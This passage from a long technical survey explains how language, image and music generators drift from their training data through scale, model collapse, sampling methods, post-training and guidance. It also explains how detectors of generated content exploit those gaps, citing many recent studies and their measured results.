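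Mahapatra trained four versions of a 410-million-parameter model to show that the training objective matters. Three of them received a bonus for spreading their probability over more words. A weak bonus moved the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. The strongest moved it to 0.78 and made the text much less repetitive. It also raised the model's perplexity from 48 to 787, an increase in loss of 2.8 nats per token. So this version matched its training text better on the average of these 24 features but much worse overall. An average near 1 can combine features that are far too common with others that are far too rare.

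*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) compared sizes more cleanly, using Tülu 3, a set of open models post-trained from Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three sizes received the same instruction-tuning data and nearly the same later training. The data contain accidental patterns. For example, answers to questions in Malay and Indonesian are unusually short, and a certain phrase about writing a Python function goes with answers that have no introduction.

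Murray and colleagues measured how strongly each model had learned three such patterns. They added the trigger to ordinary questions, for instance by translating the questions into Malay, and counted how much more often the behavior appeared. All three models had learned the patterns. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with size, and three patterns and three sizes are too few to establish one.

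Scaling up a model should not remove a pattern that is in its training data. Murray and colleagues traced one such pattern to the tuning data of the 8-billion-parameter model, which often ended its answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct". In the tuning data, 93% of the answers to such problems included the phrase. When they removed it from the data, the model never used it. In this case the tuning data differs from ordinary writing, and more parameters only help a model imitate the tuning data.

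### When the extra data are generated

More training data can also mean more generated data, because much of the new text and imagery on the web comes from models. The next model then trains on data with the previous model's gaps. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, which showed that the tails of the original distribution disappear when models train indiscriminately on generated material.

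Rare items can be lost even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly. Suppose each model after the first is trained on a sample of the previous model's output, as large as the previous model's training set. An item that appears once in the first set has a 37% chance of not appearing in the second, and if it is missing, no later model can reproduce it. By the fifth round, 73% of these items have disappeared, and the rest are on average almost four times as common as in the first set. The size of the training set doesn't change these percentages.

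In actual models, the sampling error in the example above is one of three sources of error that build up over the rounds, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). The other two are the limits of what a network can represent and the imperfections of its training. The generated distribution can widen instead of narrowing. In a test with artificial data, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the generated samples spread out further with each round when only about a tenth of the training data was fresh.

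The main reply is that developers keep their real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that models avoid collapse when generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. In the example, the original singleton would then stay in every later training set. Its share of the data could still drift, but by less each time, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites researchers who think many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups.

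Whether keeping the real data prevents collapse depends on the definition of collapse. It seems to prevent models from getting worse every round until they are useless. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the speech recognizers with an error ratio of 1.46 had collapsed after a single round.

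Too much generated data can also reduce the benefit of a small amount of real data. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) adapted a recognizer to a new type of speech with one hour of real recordings and a varying amount of synthetic speech. The error rate was 24.6% with 1 hour of synthetic speech, 16.8% with 25 hours and 20.3% with 54 hours. Without any real recordings, it was about 22% with either 25 or 54 hours. Adding four more hours of real speech to the best mixture lowered the error rate to 14.6%.

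## What sampling and post-training change

More parameters and data bring a language model's probabilities closer to those of its training text, but users see only text sampled from the model, usually after post-training. The sampling routine often alters the probabilities before drawing from them. Post-training and sampling can both move the output away from the data distribution the model learned.

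### Three ways to alter a next-word distribution

Suppose a model continues the sentence "The cat is asleep on the" and assigns probability to only six words, one of them ungrammatical. The table shows the model's probabilities, in percent, and how three common changes alter them.

| Next word | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor | 40 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
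| sofa | 25 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| bed | 15 | 8.6 | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| roof | 12 | 5.5 | 0 | 13.0 |
| piano | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| because | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which shifts 21% of the total to "floor" but leaves every word possible. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable words and rescales them. In this example, it removes 20% of the probability, including "roof", which is a good answer. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities total at least p. It removes 8%, the combined share of "piano" and "because".

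Even if the model's probabilities were exactly right, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling would each make its output differ from real text. The KL divergence between the original distribution and the altered one is 0.17 nats for the temperature change. It is infinite for top-k and nucleus sampling, because they give zero probability to words that should sometimes occur. The effect also builds up over a text. If nucleus sampling removed 8% of the probability at every step, only about one in 4,200 texts of 100 words from the unaltered model would consist entirely of words that nucleus sampling allows.

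### Why developers cut off the tail

A language model's probabilities are not exactly right, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed how much the errors can affect the text it generates. In the study, GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, continued the openings of web pages. Beam search, which looks for a continuation with a high overall probability, got stuck in loops. In a story about unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities instead gave incoherent text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

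Holtzman and colleagues blame the incoherence on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. If the tail had 2% of the probability at every step, 98% of 200-token passages would contain at least one token from it, and the model would then have to continue from its own mistake. The loops form because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another.

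"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposed nucleus sampling because the number of reasonable next words varies. After "The cat is asleep on top", almost all the probability is on "of", and top-k with k = 3 would still allow two poor choices. The paper compared the methods by measuring how predictable each generated text was to GPT-2. Plain sampling produced text that was less predictable than human text, while beam search and top-k produced text that was more predictable. Nucleus sampling came closest to the human value, partly because p could be adjusted to match it.

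Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is a possible continuation. For example, if the model's estimates are never off by more than 4 percentage points, "piano" at 5% must be possible, but "because" at 3% might not be. However, a threshold also removes words that are rare but correct.

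A larger model should put less probability on nonsense and so need less truncation, but a fixed truncation threshold doesn't adapt. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes up to 10% of the probability at each step, no matter how accurate the model is.

### How far sampling moves the statistics

In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) used one model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with 37 sampling configurations to generate counterparts to 2,000 human texts. They measured, among other things, the average number of words a text runs before repeated words make up more than 28% of them. It was 95 for the human texts and ranged from 24 to an extrapolated 15,000 for the generated ones. Sampling alone can therefore make vocabulary much less or much more varied than in human writing.

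Detectability varied almost as much. The AUROC of a detector that scores how predictable a text is ranged from above 0.99 to about 0.01. Even at 0.01 the generated texts are detectable, because the detector ranked nearly all of them on the wrong side of the human ones, and reversing its scores would separate the two almost perfectly. A classifier that Dubois and colleagues trained on a mixture of all the configurations was at least 95% accurate on each of them.

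Grammar reacts much less to sampling, as Milička and colleagues found when they varied the temperature.

### What happens to the probabilities in post-training

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared the branching factor of base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The branching factor is the effective number of choices for the next token, calculated as e raised to the average entropy per token. It is 4.5 for the six words in the example, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 2.9.

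Post-training cut the branching factor 2 to 5 times overall, and at the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. If these values held for the first five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective ways to begin, and the post-trained model 2.5. A branching factor of 1.2 is roughly equivalent to choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 would keep only the more likely token, and a temperature of 0.5 would change the split to 99.7% and 0.3%. Sampling settings therefore matter less after post-training, because there is little variation left for them to remove.

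Yang and colleagues also gave base models a short opening in the style of a post-trained model, and the branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model toward predictable text that the base model could already produce. If so, the post-trained model may retain the base model's knowledge of other styles, even though it rarely uses them.

The effect of post-training on style depends on the kind of text. Milička and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one tuned for chat and one for continuing text, which is not a true base model but had less training as an assistant. The two differed mainly in fiction and were about the same in news and academic prose. They also found that the base version of Llama 3.1 was closest to human English, and that OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 did well too, even on the explicit references that most newer models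 overused. Reinhart and colleagues similarly found that instruction tuning causes most of the excess in certain grammatical constructions.

Post-training can also remove a habit. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in essays by twelve models. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters used 0.49 per 1,000 words, and its instruction-tuned version used none. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17. The samples are small, with about ten essays per model and condition. The base versions of the GPT and Claude models are not public, so nobody outside the companies can check how much of their excess came from post-training.

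### Where variety is lost

A post-trained model can also give nearly the same answer every time. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks that reward unpredictability, such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any regular pattern. Base models did better than their post-trained versions at generating random numbers, playing games of this kind and writing original text.

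In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, from the base model through each stage of post-training. All of them have 7 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the differences. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they collected 16 answers and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

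| Version | Supervised tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning alone, which rewarded answers that a program could check, barely reduced diversity. Most of the loss came from supervised tuning and preference training, and it depended on the examples. The reasoning model learned from the outputs of two other models and lost the most diversity in supervised tuning. The chat model's examples came from more sources, but its supervised tuning started from the supervised-tuned reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the examples and the training order.

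The reasoning model's short stories became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. Their lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this part by measuring diversity among correct answers only. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety in correct answers. In a set of simple programming problems, only 38% remained.

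### Four pairs without a significant difference

Mahapatra concludes the opposite, that post-training neither causes nor worsens stylistic divergence. The study compares four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models using the same 24-feature average as before, where a score of 1 means the output matches the training text.

| Pair | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
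| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The score rose in three of the four pairs, by a factor of 2.4 to 13. None of the changes is statistically significant, because a few features, such as headings, dominate each average and make it very variable. Treating each pair as one observation gives a typical increase by a factor of 2.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a halving to a 17-fold increase. Even if all four scores had risen, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual 5% threshold.

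The comparison has two further weaknesses. The Mistral pair combines version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned one, and the prompts are requests for essays, which base models aren't trained to answer. The results therefore don't contradict the studies that found large differences, but they show that text from base models can also be far from their training text, at least on prompts like these.

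### Different models, similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. Similarity is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

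*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores need a better baseline. Answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Among pairs of the original answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, so the excess similarity is real but much smaller than it first seemed.

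The answers do concentrate on a few ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. The share was 90% in the answers Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity.

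Neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without human answers, similarity between models doesn't show a distributional gap, because two models that imitated the same data perfectly would also give similar answers. It also doesn't show that post-training caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible causes.

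Asking for variety helps a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the prompt, for example to ask for a poet's startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, and the increase was not statistically significant.

### Guidance in image generators

Diffusion models have their own setting that reduces variety, called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt c and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

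prediction = ε(x, c) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)],

where x is the noisy image, ε is the network's prediction and w is the strength of the guidance. With w = 0, the program uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. With higher values, it approximately draws from the distribution

p(x | c) · p(c | x)^w,

after rescaling. The second factor is the probability that the prompt fits the image, so guidance favors images that match the prompt unmistakably.

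Suppose half of all goldfish photographs are clear close-ups that fit the word "goldfish" with a probability of 95%, and half show murky tanks and fit it with a probability of 50%. Guidance with w = 1 lowers the share of murky tanks from 50% to 34%, and w = 4 lowers it to 7%. The network can still generate murky tanks, but at w = 4 the sampler rarely produces one.

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, who introduced the method, measured the trade-off on 64×64 ImageNet images. They used FID, where lower is better, and the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the objects confidently.

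| Guidance strength w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66 |
| 4 | 26 | 260 |

A little guidance improved both scores, probably because it removes some of the model's failed images, much as truncation removes a language model's unreliable low-probability tokens. Strong guidance made the objects far easier to recognize but made the collection of images much less like the real one. Every row used the same network, so a larger one would not remove this gap as long as users keep the guidance strong.

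### Fine-tuning on the target text

If training as an assistant separates a model from ordinary writing, further training on ordinary writing should bring it closer. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tried this in *When Detection Fails*, training GPT-4o further on at most 2,000 tweets and comparing its output with 11,000 human tweets on political and social controversies.

The table gives the chance that a random generated tweet has more of a feature than a random human one, minus the chance of the reverse. Zero means no difference. The value of 0.92 for emojis before the additional training corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96, so counting emojis alone would have identified most of the generated tweets.

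| Feature | GPT-4o | After fine-tuning on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

After fine-tuning, most features were close to the human values. The exceptions include hashtags, which went from too common to too rare, perhaps because the training tweets were on random topics. Almost all differences also shrank in three smaller models, one with only a billion parameters. Fine-tuning didn't change the number of parameters and added very little data, so the training objective, rather than scale, had kept these features different from human writing.

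However, the test measures each feature separately, so it doesn't show whether the generated tweets combine features as human tweets do, or whether their content varies as much.

### Why developers accept these gaps

Most users want one good answer rather than a representative sample, so variety that consists of wrong answers is useless to them. In the Olmo 3 study, the base model and the post-trained models each solved at least 94% of a set of school mathematics problems within 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the base model solved 56% and the reasoning model 93%.

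The same preference appears in stories, where there is no correct answer. The post-trained models' stories were much more alike than the base model's, but another language model acting as judge preferred them in more than 97% of comparisons. The model that had received only reinforcement learning kept nearly all of its variety and won about half. The judge saw only two stories at a time, so it could not penalize a model for giving different users the same story.

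People often choose generated text too. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), ten annotators judged texts in Chinese, Russian and Arabic and preferred the human text in about half of the cases. When they could easily tell which text a person had written, they tended to choose it. When the origin was harder to recognize, they chose the generated text at least two-thirds of the time. The annotators were researchers who work with language models, so other readers might choose differently.

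Closer imitation of human text could therefore make a product less popular. It could also lower the product's test scores, since West and Potts found that models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on tasks that need unpredictability. Milička and colleagues argue that companies train for technical benchmarks because good results attract attention and programmers are paying customers, and that neither gives companies much reason to preserve a wide range of styles.

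## How detectors use the gaps

A detector gives each text, image or recording a score and labels the item as generated if the score is above some threshold. If generated items had exactly the same distribution as real ones, the two sets of scores would also have the same distribution, and no threshold could separate them. A detector can therefore serve as a two-sample test. If researchers score a collection of real items and a collection of generated ones, and the AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, the two distributions differ. But most people who use a detector want to classify a single item, and a gap that is detectable across a collection may be too small for that.

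### A limit on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) derives an upper limit on any detector's AUROC from the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text. TV is the largest difference between the two in how often any yes-or-no property occurs.

A detector with a fixed threshold is itself a yes-or-no property, because it flags some texts and leaves others alone. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of generated texts that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags. The difference between the two can't exceed TV, so

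TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

Lowering the threshold step by step raises the false positive rate from 0 to 1, and the AUROC is the area under the resulting curve of TPR against FPR. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The area under it gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

A detector can reach an AUROC of at most 0.595 when the TV is 0.1, and at most 0.875 when it is 0.5. For the loaded die described earlier, with a TV of 0.52, the limit is just under 0.89, but the best detector for a single roll reaches only 0.80. For some other pairs of distributions, a detector can reach the limit exactly.

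The inequality requires a larger total variation distance (TV) when false accusations must be rare. A university that tolerates a 1% false positive rate and wants to catch 90% of generated essays needs a TV of at least 0.89. With a TV of 0.2, it can catch at most 21%.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because better models imitate human text more closely, which reduces the total variation distance (TV) between the two. To test whether TV falls as models improve, they used several sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They sorted its vocabulary into five groups and compared how often short sequences of groups occurred in its output and in web text like its training data. The estimated TV fell as the model grew, for every sequence length. The exact TV also fell with network size in a separate test, which used small networks and an artificial language whose probabilities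 were known.

Both tests support the assumption for models trained only to imitate text. But sorting the vocabulary into five groups hides most differences in word choice, so the TV between full texts is probably much larger than the estimates. GPT-2 is also a base model, and post-training usually moves a model's text away from human writing, so a larger chatbot isn't necessarily harder to detect than a small one.

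### How small gaps add up

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but object that it covers only one item at a time. Someone checking whether a program runs a social media account can look at hundreds of posts. The total variation distance between human and machine collections of n posts grows with n and approaches 1 exponentially fast, so detection is always possible in principle unless the two distributions are identical.

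Suppose 55% of generated posts and 45% of human posts contain a dash, and the two kinds differ in no other way. The TV for one post is then 0.10. The table gives approximate AUROCs for a detector that counts the posts with dashes in each account, both for this gap and for one half as large.

| Posts per account | AUROC, 55% against 45% | AUROC, 52.5% against 47.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
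| 10 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.92 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of posts needed for the same AUROC. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the number of items needed grows as 1/TV². KL divergence also shows why evidence builds up, because it adds across independent items. If one document has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from human text, 100 such documents together have 2 nats, at which point Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the TV.

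Detectors need fewer texts when models do something that people almost never do. Reinhart and colleagues found that 23% of GPT-4o's texts contained the word "tapestry", and that the model used it at 155 times the human rate. If the word therefore appears in roughly 0.15% of human texts of the same length, ten independent GPT-4o texts will contain it at least once 93% of the time, compared with about 1.5% of the time for ten human texts.

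Longer texts help for the same reason. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, lists text length and the number of texts as factors that the original limit omits. But a teacher often has only one essay of fixed length, and an account can mix human and generated posts, which weakens the evidence from each one. The best possible detector would also need to know the distributions of human and generated text exactly, so real detectors use only part of the available evidence.

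### Word probabilities in text

Many text detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, called the scoring model. Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, describe the idea behind them: generated text consists mostly of words with high probability, while human text is more variable. A common version of the score is

score = [ln f(x) − μ] / σ,

where f(x) is the probability that the scoring model gives to the words of the text. The program works out what ln f(x) would be if the scoring model had chosen each word itself, given the same preceding words, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that quantity.

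Suppose every word in a 100-word text is a choice like the earlier one among six endings for "The cat is asleep on the". A writer who picks words exactly as often as the scoring model expects gets an average score of 0. A generator with a temperature of 0.5 picks the likely words too often and averages about 4.5, which is 4.5 standard deviations higher. On a single word, the generator would average only 0.45, too low to identify it as a generator, but its average score grows with the square root of the text's length.

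The example also shows the main weakness of these detectors. Their scores depend heavily on the sampling settings, as Dubois and colleagues found.

Detectors did very well on the early models. OpenAI trained a classifier on GPT-2's output in 2019. Sadasivan and colleagues tested the larger version on 1,000 texts by the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, and it caught all of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

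Newer collections are harder for detectors. Fu and colleagues built one with nearly 94,000 pairs, each matching a human text with one that a language model had written, polished or rewritten. They used 17 models, 13 of them commercial. Methods that had scored AUROCs above 0.9 on earlier collections did clearly worse on this one. Fu and colleagues blame the detectors' training, in which developers adjusted the scoring model to imitate the generators in the training data. They instead trained the scoring model to give human texts a score near 0 and generated texts a fixed positive score. Their detector averaged an AUROC of 0.935 on one part of the collection. The new method used the same training data as the old ones, so the older detectors had missed evidence in the texts.

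Specialized writing is also hard for general detectors to classify. In *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on abstracts and reviews of machine learning papers from before ChatGPT, along with abstracts polished by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and reviews and review summaries written by the same models. They measured F1, which combines the share of a class that a detector finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. Three general detectors averaged 53, 54 and 78 out of 100. A classifier that the team trained on abstracts and review summaries from all three models averaged 98.5, so even polishing leaves a detectable trace in this kind of text.

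A version of the classifier trained only on Claude's review summaries scored about 92 on review summaries and 67 on abstracts, with wide variation between training runs. So the traces differ between kinds of text as well as between models.

The same feature can suggest machine authorship in one kind of text and human authorship in another. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted constructions of the form "not X, but Y" in English texts by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, against 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, they used them 1.3 times, against 8.2 for people. The samples are small, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correction for the seven kinds of text compared. If both differences are real, a detector that treats frequent use of this construction as a sign of machine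 text would tend to be right about speeches and wrong about informal answers.

### Decoder traces and learned features in images

Some image detectors look for spectral traces, such as the regular peaks that a generator's decoder leaves. Others use learned features, the lists of numbers that a network trained for another purpose computes from a picture, and add a small classifier to separate real pictures from generated ones. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that many detectors of both types depend largely on traces of the decoder, rather than on errors in the content such as an impossible hand.

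Nebioglu and colleagues studied photographs in which a latent diffusion model had replaced one region. Although the user changes only that region, the decoder redraws the whole picture and slightly alters the spectrum everywhere. They attribute 97% of the change in the unedited part to the encoder and decoder. One detector flagged 91% of real photographs that had only passed through the encoder and decoder. Replacing all the generated content with real content changed the detector's flagging rate by only about one percentage point.

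On edited pictures that lacked the decoder's trace, the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from above 90% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A detector that uses learned features fell from 70% to 56%. The accuracy of 153 human participants also fell, from 63.8% to 56.2%, so the trace is faintly visible or at least affects how natural a picture looks. A high score from one of these detectors is therefore good evidence that a decoder has processed a picture, but weak evidence about whether anything in it is invented.

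### From older image generators to newer ones

Redesigning a decoder changes its trace, so a detector that learned the old trace may miss the new one. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors on paintings in ten styles, some by human artists and some by Latent Diffusion or Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each detector was an existing network with fixed weights and one trainable layer on top. They then tested the detectors on 10,000 human paintings new to the detectors and 10,000 pictures by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different architecture.

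Balanced accuracy averages the share of generated pictures and the share of human pictures that a detector labels correctly. The table's last three columns are for the test with the new generator.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, old generators | Balanced accuracy, new generator | Generated pictures missed | Human paintings flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 78.3% | 43% | 0.2% | 0.97 |
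| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 76.4% | 44% | 2.7% | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2% | 71.6% | 53% | 4.3% | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 71.3% | 54% | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 58% | 8.2% | 0.80 |

The AUROCs fell much less than the accuracies. The detector with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, still ranked a generated picture above a human-made one 97% of the time. But the new generator's pictures scored lower than the old generators' pictures had, and 43% of them fell below the threshold set on the old generators. A lower threshold would catch many more of these pictures, but choosing it requires examples from the new generator.

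Detection rates also varied by style. On average, the detectors caught 76% of the generated pictures in the style of ukiyo-e, Japanese woodblock prints with flat colors and bold outlines, and 34% of those in the style of realism. The generated pictures also differed most from human ones, as measured by FID, in the ukiyo-e style.

Other detectors lost accuracy on the image generators of 2026. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent detectors on pictures by OpenAI's GPT Image2 and Google's Nano Banana2. For each generator, they compared 726 generated pictures with 726 real ones, including photographs, documents, receipts, web pages and posters. Some of the generated pictures were real ones that the model had partly edited. The table compares the detectors' accuracy on these pictures with their results on GenImage, a public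 collection of pictures by earlier generators.

| Detector | GenImage | GPT Image2 | Nano Banana2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 91.6% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| PGC | 98.3% | 57.2% | 72.8% |
| GAPL | 96.7% | 75.1% | 81.1% |
| IAPL | 96.7% | 70.4% | 72.3% |

Better generators are only one possible cause of the drop. Every picture was also shrunk to 320×320 pixels, compressed and slightly blurred to imitate what happens to pictures online. On natural scenes, PGC wrongly flagged 80.6% of the real pictures, which better generators can't explain. The processing, the unusual subjects and the new generators all changed at once, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

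A new detector from the same group, trained on half of this material, was 88% to 96% accurate on the other half, depending on the generator and the kind of picture. Pictures from both generators therefore still differ measurably from real ones, even after shrinking and compression. The detector was least accurate on documents and web pages, perhaps because they have little natural texture.

The best result on unseen generators comes from learned features. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., 2026) briefly fine-tunes DINOv3, a network that learned from pictures without captions or labels, to separate real from generated pictures. The resulting detector averaged an AUROC of 0.974 across 14 generators it had not seen in training. On GPT Image 2, it reached 0.907, while eleven other detectors, including some retrained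 on the same data, ranged from 0.29 to 0.83.

In these results, detection doesn't get steadily worse as generators get newer. The older detector B-Free had an AUROC of 1.00 on Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.73 on GPT Image 2, but 0.97 on Nano Banana Pro, another recent generator. Generators from different companies leave different traces in their pictures, and a detector's success depends on whether its training covered similar traces.

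Giakoumoglou and colleagues also showed how a detector comes to depend on particular generators. With DINOv3's weights fixed, their detector scored 0.994 on new pictures from its training collection and 0.988 on generators from another collection. When they adjusted the weights and chose the version that did best on the training collection, the score rose to 0.999 on that collection but fell to 0.950 on the other generators, because the network had learned traces specific to the training generators. A developer who tested only on familiar generators would not notice the drop. Choosing the version that did best on a separately collected set of pictures instead gave 0.997 on the other generators.

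### Generated music

The same weakness appears in music. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) ran four public detectors on the same tracks after removing recordings known to overlap with some of their training data. The generated tracks came from Suno, Udio and AIME, a collection covering nine generators. The real ones came from the Free Music Archive, a library of openly licensed music, and from other websites. On the 562 test tracks that all four detectors could process, the AUROCs were 0.982 for ArtifactNet, 0.761 for a detector from the streaming service Deezer, 0.299 for SpecTTTra and 0.284 for CLAM.

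An AUROC of 0.284 means CLAM usually gave real tracks higher scores than generated ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.716, but a user who doesn't know which tracks are generated can't tell that a reversal is needed. With its standard threshold, CLAM flagged 89% of the generated tracks and 94% of the real ones.

The two better detectors failed in different places. For the table, Oh chose each detector's threshold on a separate set of tracks so that it flagged at most 5% of the real tracks.

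| Tracks | ArtifactNet | Deezer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, share flagged | 93% | 33% |
| Suno, share flagged | 90% | 97% |
| Udio, share flagged | 65% | 88% |
| Real music from FMA, share flagged | 4% | 2% |
| Real music from other websites, share flagged | 0% | 21% |

The Deezer detector would look excellent if it were tested only on Suno tracks and FMA recordings. The 21% is probably 8 tracks out of 38, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, but it is almost certainly higher than 2%.

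### Compression, editing and false accusations

Most material online has been compressed, resized or edited several times. This can create traces like the ones a detector uses, or hide those left by the generator, as in strongly compressed Stable Diffusion images. Learned features are sometimes more reliable. In tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, their detector's performance fell less than that of the others when pictures were smaller, noisier, blurrier or more compressed. They think this is because DINOv3 learned to give similar features to differently scaled and blurred versions of a picture. Rewording a text also weakens text detectors, though Sadasivan and colleagues found that it affected trained classifiers less than detectors that use only word probabilities.

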